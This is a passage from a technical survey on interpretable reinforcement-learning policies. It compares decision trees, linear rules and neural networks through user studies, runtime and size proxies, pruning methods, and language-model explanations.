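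Piecewise linear policies may be harder to read than the tree and the list, which had a fixed action at the end of each path. Replacing that action with a linear rule brings back some of the arithmetic that slowed people down. Kohler and colleagues cite three earlier user studies in which people also found decision trees easier to understand than models with equations. They count linear rules and oblique trees among the models with equations.

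Driving has been studied less. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* includes a user study that presents driving policies as a tree, a paragraph of text and a neural network. The text version is a useful comparison because any advantage a tree has over a network may come partly from the tree's layout.

Qian and colleagues showed 50 people a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action it would choose in each of four game states. They recorded accuracy, time and trust. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same task with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. Both studies used only one kind of model, so they can't show that trees are easier to follow than other models.

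This tree's 16 inputs are unnamed numbers from a neural network that processes the screen. A participant can check that feature 13 is above 0.81 and reach the right leaf without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The participants probably worked from a different tree than the printed one, because the published questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the printed tree begins by testing feature 13.

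None of these tests asked people to find a fault or predict where a policy would fail. Results from a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan suggest that this would be a harder test. The trees in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* earned similar rewards, from 859 to 911. But over ten episodes, a four-leaf tree with two variables per rule made no unsafe lane changes, while a four-leaf tree with one variable per rule made 30. It is unknown whether a reader could have told the two apart by reading them.

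### Decision time and program size

User studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues replaced them with measurements a computer can make. They followed Lipton (2018) in distinguishing between working out a single decision and reading the whole model. They used the time a processor takes to compute one action as a measure of the first, and the program's size in bytes as a measure of the second.

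A decision tree can be quicker to follow than a small neural network but longer to read in full. A full tree of depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves, but one decision uses only seven tests and one leaf. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output has 45 weights and constants, but every decision needs 36 multiplications.

Kohler and colleagues used DAgger and related methods to train about 40,000 policies to imitate neural teachers. These were linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 16 units each. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

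They also rewrote the policies as plain Python, with every sum and test written out. Without this step, policies of the same type had almost the same measurements regardless of size, because the libraries that ran them hid the differences.

Trees had shorter decision times than networks, but networks sometimes had smaller program sizes than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best across all tasks. By either measure, a network offered the best balance of reward and readability on the lunar lander, and a tree did on Pong. Only reasonably simple policies succeeded on Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 state variables. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable the good policies were.

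As a further check, Kohler and colleagues gave a verifier 500 random queries per task about whether any state in a given box leads to an action in a given range. They timed the verifier only on ReLU networks, since trees need different software. When the answer was no, verification time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to run.

This agrees with the complexity results for networks, and the decision times agree with the earlier user studies. But nobody read the 40,000 policies, and the time a processor takes to run a policy doesn't directly measure how hard it is for a person to follow. A processor multiplies two numbers about as quickly as it compares them, whereas a person can see at once that −0.58 is below −0.05 but may need paper to work out 4.57 × 0.013. Decision time therefore probably understates how much easier axis-aligned tests are to read than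 weighted sums. Program size is also an imperfect measure of readability, because rounding a weight from ten digits to two makes a program much shorter but barely easier to understand.

### Readable by design, or merely small

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Wabartha and Pineau build on this argument. A second model used to explain a network's decisions may explain them incorrectly, and a deployed policy that people can read directly doesn't need one.

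The disagreement can be large. On the lunar lander, one of Qian and colleagues' trees chose the same action as the network it imitated in 78% of states, so as an explanation of that network it was wrong in the other 22%. It also earned only 46% of the network's reward. Another simple model agreed with the network less often, in 73% of states, but earned almost twice the network's reward. As in the corridor example, closer agreement didn't mean a better policy.

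According to Kohler and colleagues, Lipton objects that one can infer very little about how interpretable a model is from its type. A deep tree, for example, can be harder to understand than a compact network. Mansour and colleagues proved that a small oblique tree solves every maze, but by Lipton's standard this doesn't establish that the tree is interpretable. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone knows that such trees are.

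The two positions are compatible. Rudin asks whether the explanation describes the policy that actually runs, and Lipton asks whether a person can take that explanation in. The HyperCombinator's linear rules meet Rudin's requirement, but its selector does not. The 769-node Pong tree meets the requirement completely, but it fails Lipton's test if the goal is to understand the whole policy.

### Cutting trees down to a readable size

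One response is to start with a large tree and remove the unnecessary parts. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, run a tree, count the visits to each node and remove the least visited nodes in batches. After removing a batch, they run the smaller tree. If its reward has fallen too far, they restore the batch, split it in half and try removing each half separately.

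On the lunar lander with continuous actions, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 and still kept most of the teacher's reward:

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 33 | 194.1 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |

The reward doesn't fall steadily, and its standard deviation is above 90 in every row. Part of the 32-leaf tree's lead over its neighbours may therefore be luck, and new test runs would give a fairer estimate. On harder tasks, the trees were well behind the teacher even before pruning. With up to 1,024 leaves, they scored 5,023 on HalfCheetah, compared with the teacher's 8,898.

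Removing rarely used branches is also risky, because branches that handle emergencies are rarely used. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some of these nodes are crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. But that reward is an average over test runs, which may not include an emergency. They also caution that the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability and that user studies are still needed.

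Kinská and colleagues can prove a limit on the loss because their tool works from a complete model of the system with finitely many states. For their robot on a hillside grid, leaving out states that the best policy never reaches shrinks the tree from 33 nodes to 21 without any loss. With an allowed loss of 0.01, nearly half of their benchmarks needed only one node, which means the same action everywhere.

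A single node still needs careful reading, because the controller picks an available action at random in any state where the node's action is unavailable, and the tree doesn't show where this happens. The guarantee also applies only from the system's starting state, so the robot's five-node tree, described earlier, shows how the robot normally succeeds but may prescribe poor actions if someone puts the robot somewhere unusual.

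### Language models as explainers

A language model can turn a program into ordinary sentences. Qian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro trace and explain one decision of their Ms. Pac-Man tree. According to its explanation, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This repeats the tree in words, and it couldn't do much more because the features have no meaning to translate.

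The explanation also falsely described the agent as highly certain in that state, on the grounds that 99.7% of the training examples in that leaf had the same action. That figure measures how well the leaf matches the network it imitates. The tree has no degree of certainty, since it always chooses action 7 there.

*Scheduling That Speaks* used ChatGPT-4.1 in a similar way and found that it could identify the variables that matter most in the program's tests. Here the variables have names, so readers can learn something about the factory from an explanation. But the paper didn't check whether the explanations helped anyone. Newer models would probably write better explanations.

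Language models could also replace the participants in user studies. Kohler and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Bashir, Bowling and Lelis to score a program by how predictable the text is to a language model when the model explains the program, but they consider this too slow for thousands of policies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises the more basic problem that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation. In that case, a correct prediction isn't evidence that the explanation would help a person.

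A solver can check many of the sentences that a language model writes about a piecewise linear policy. For the pole, a few small linear programs prove that "the motor never pushes in the direction of the lean." A solver would refute the equally plausible sentence "the harder the pole leans, the harder the motor pushes" with leans of 1.2 and 1.5, where the push is the same.
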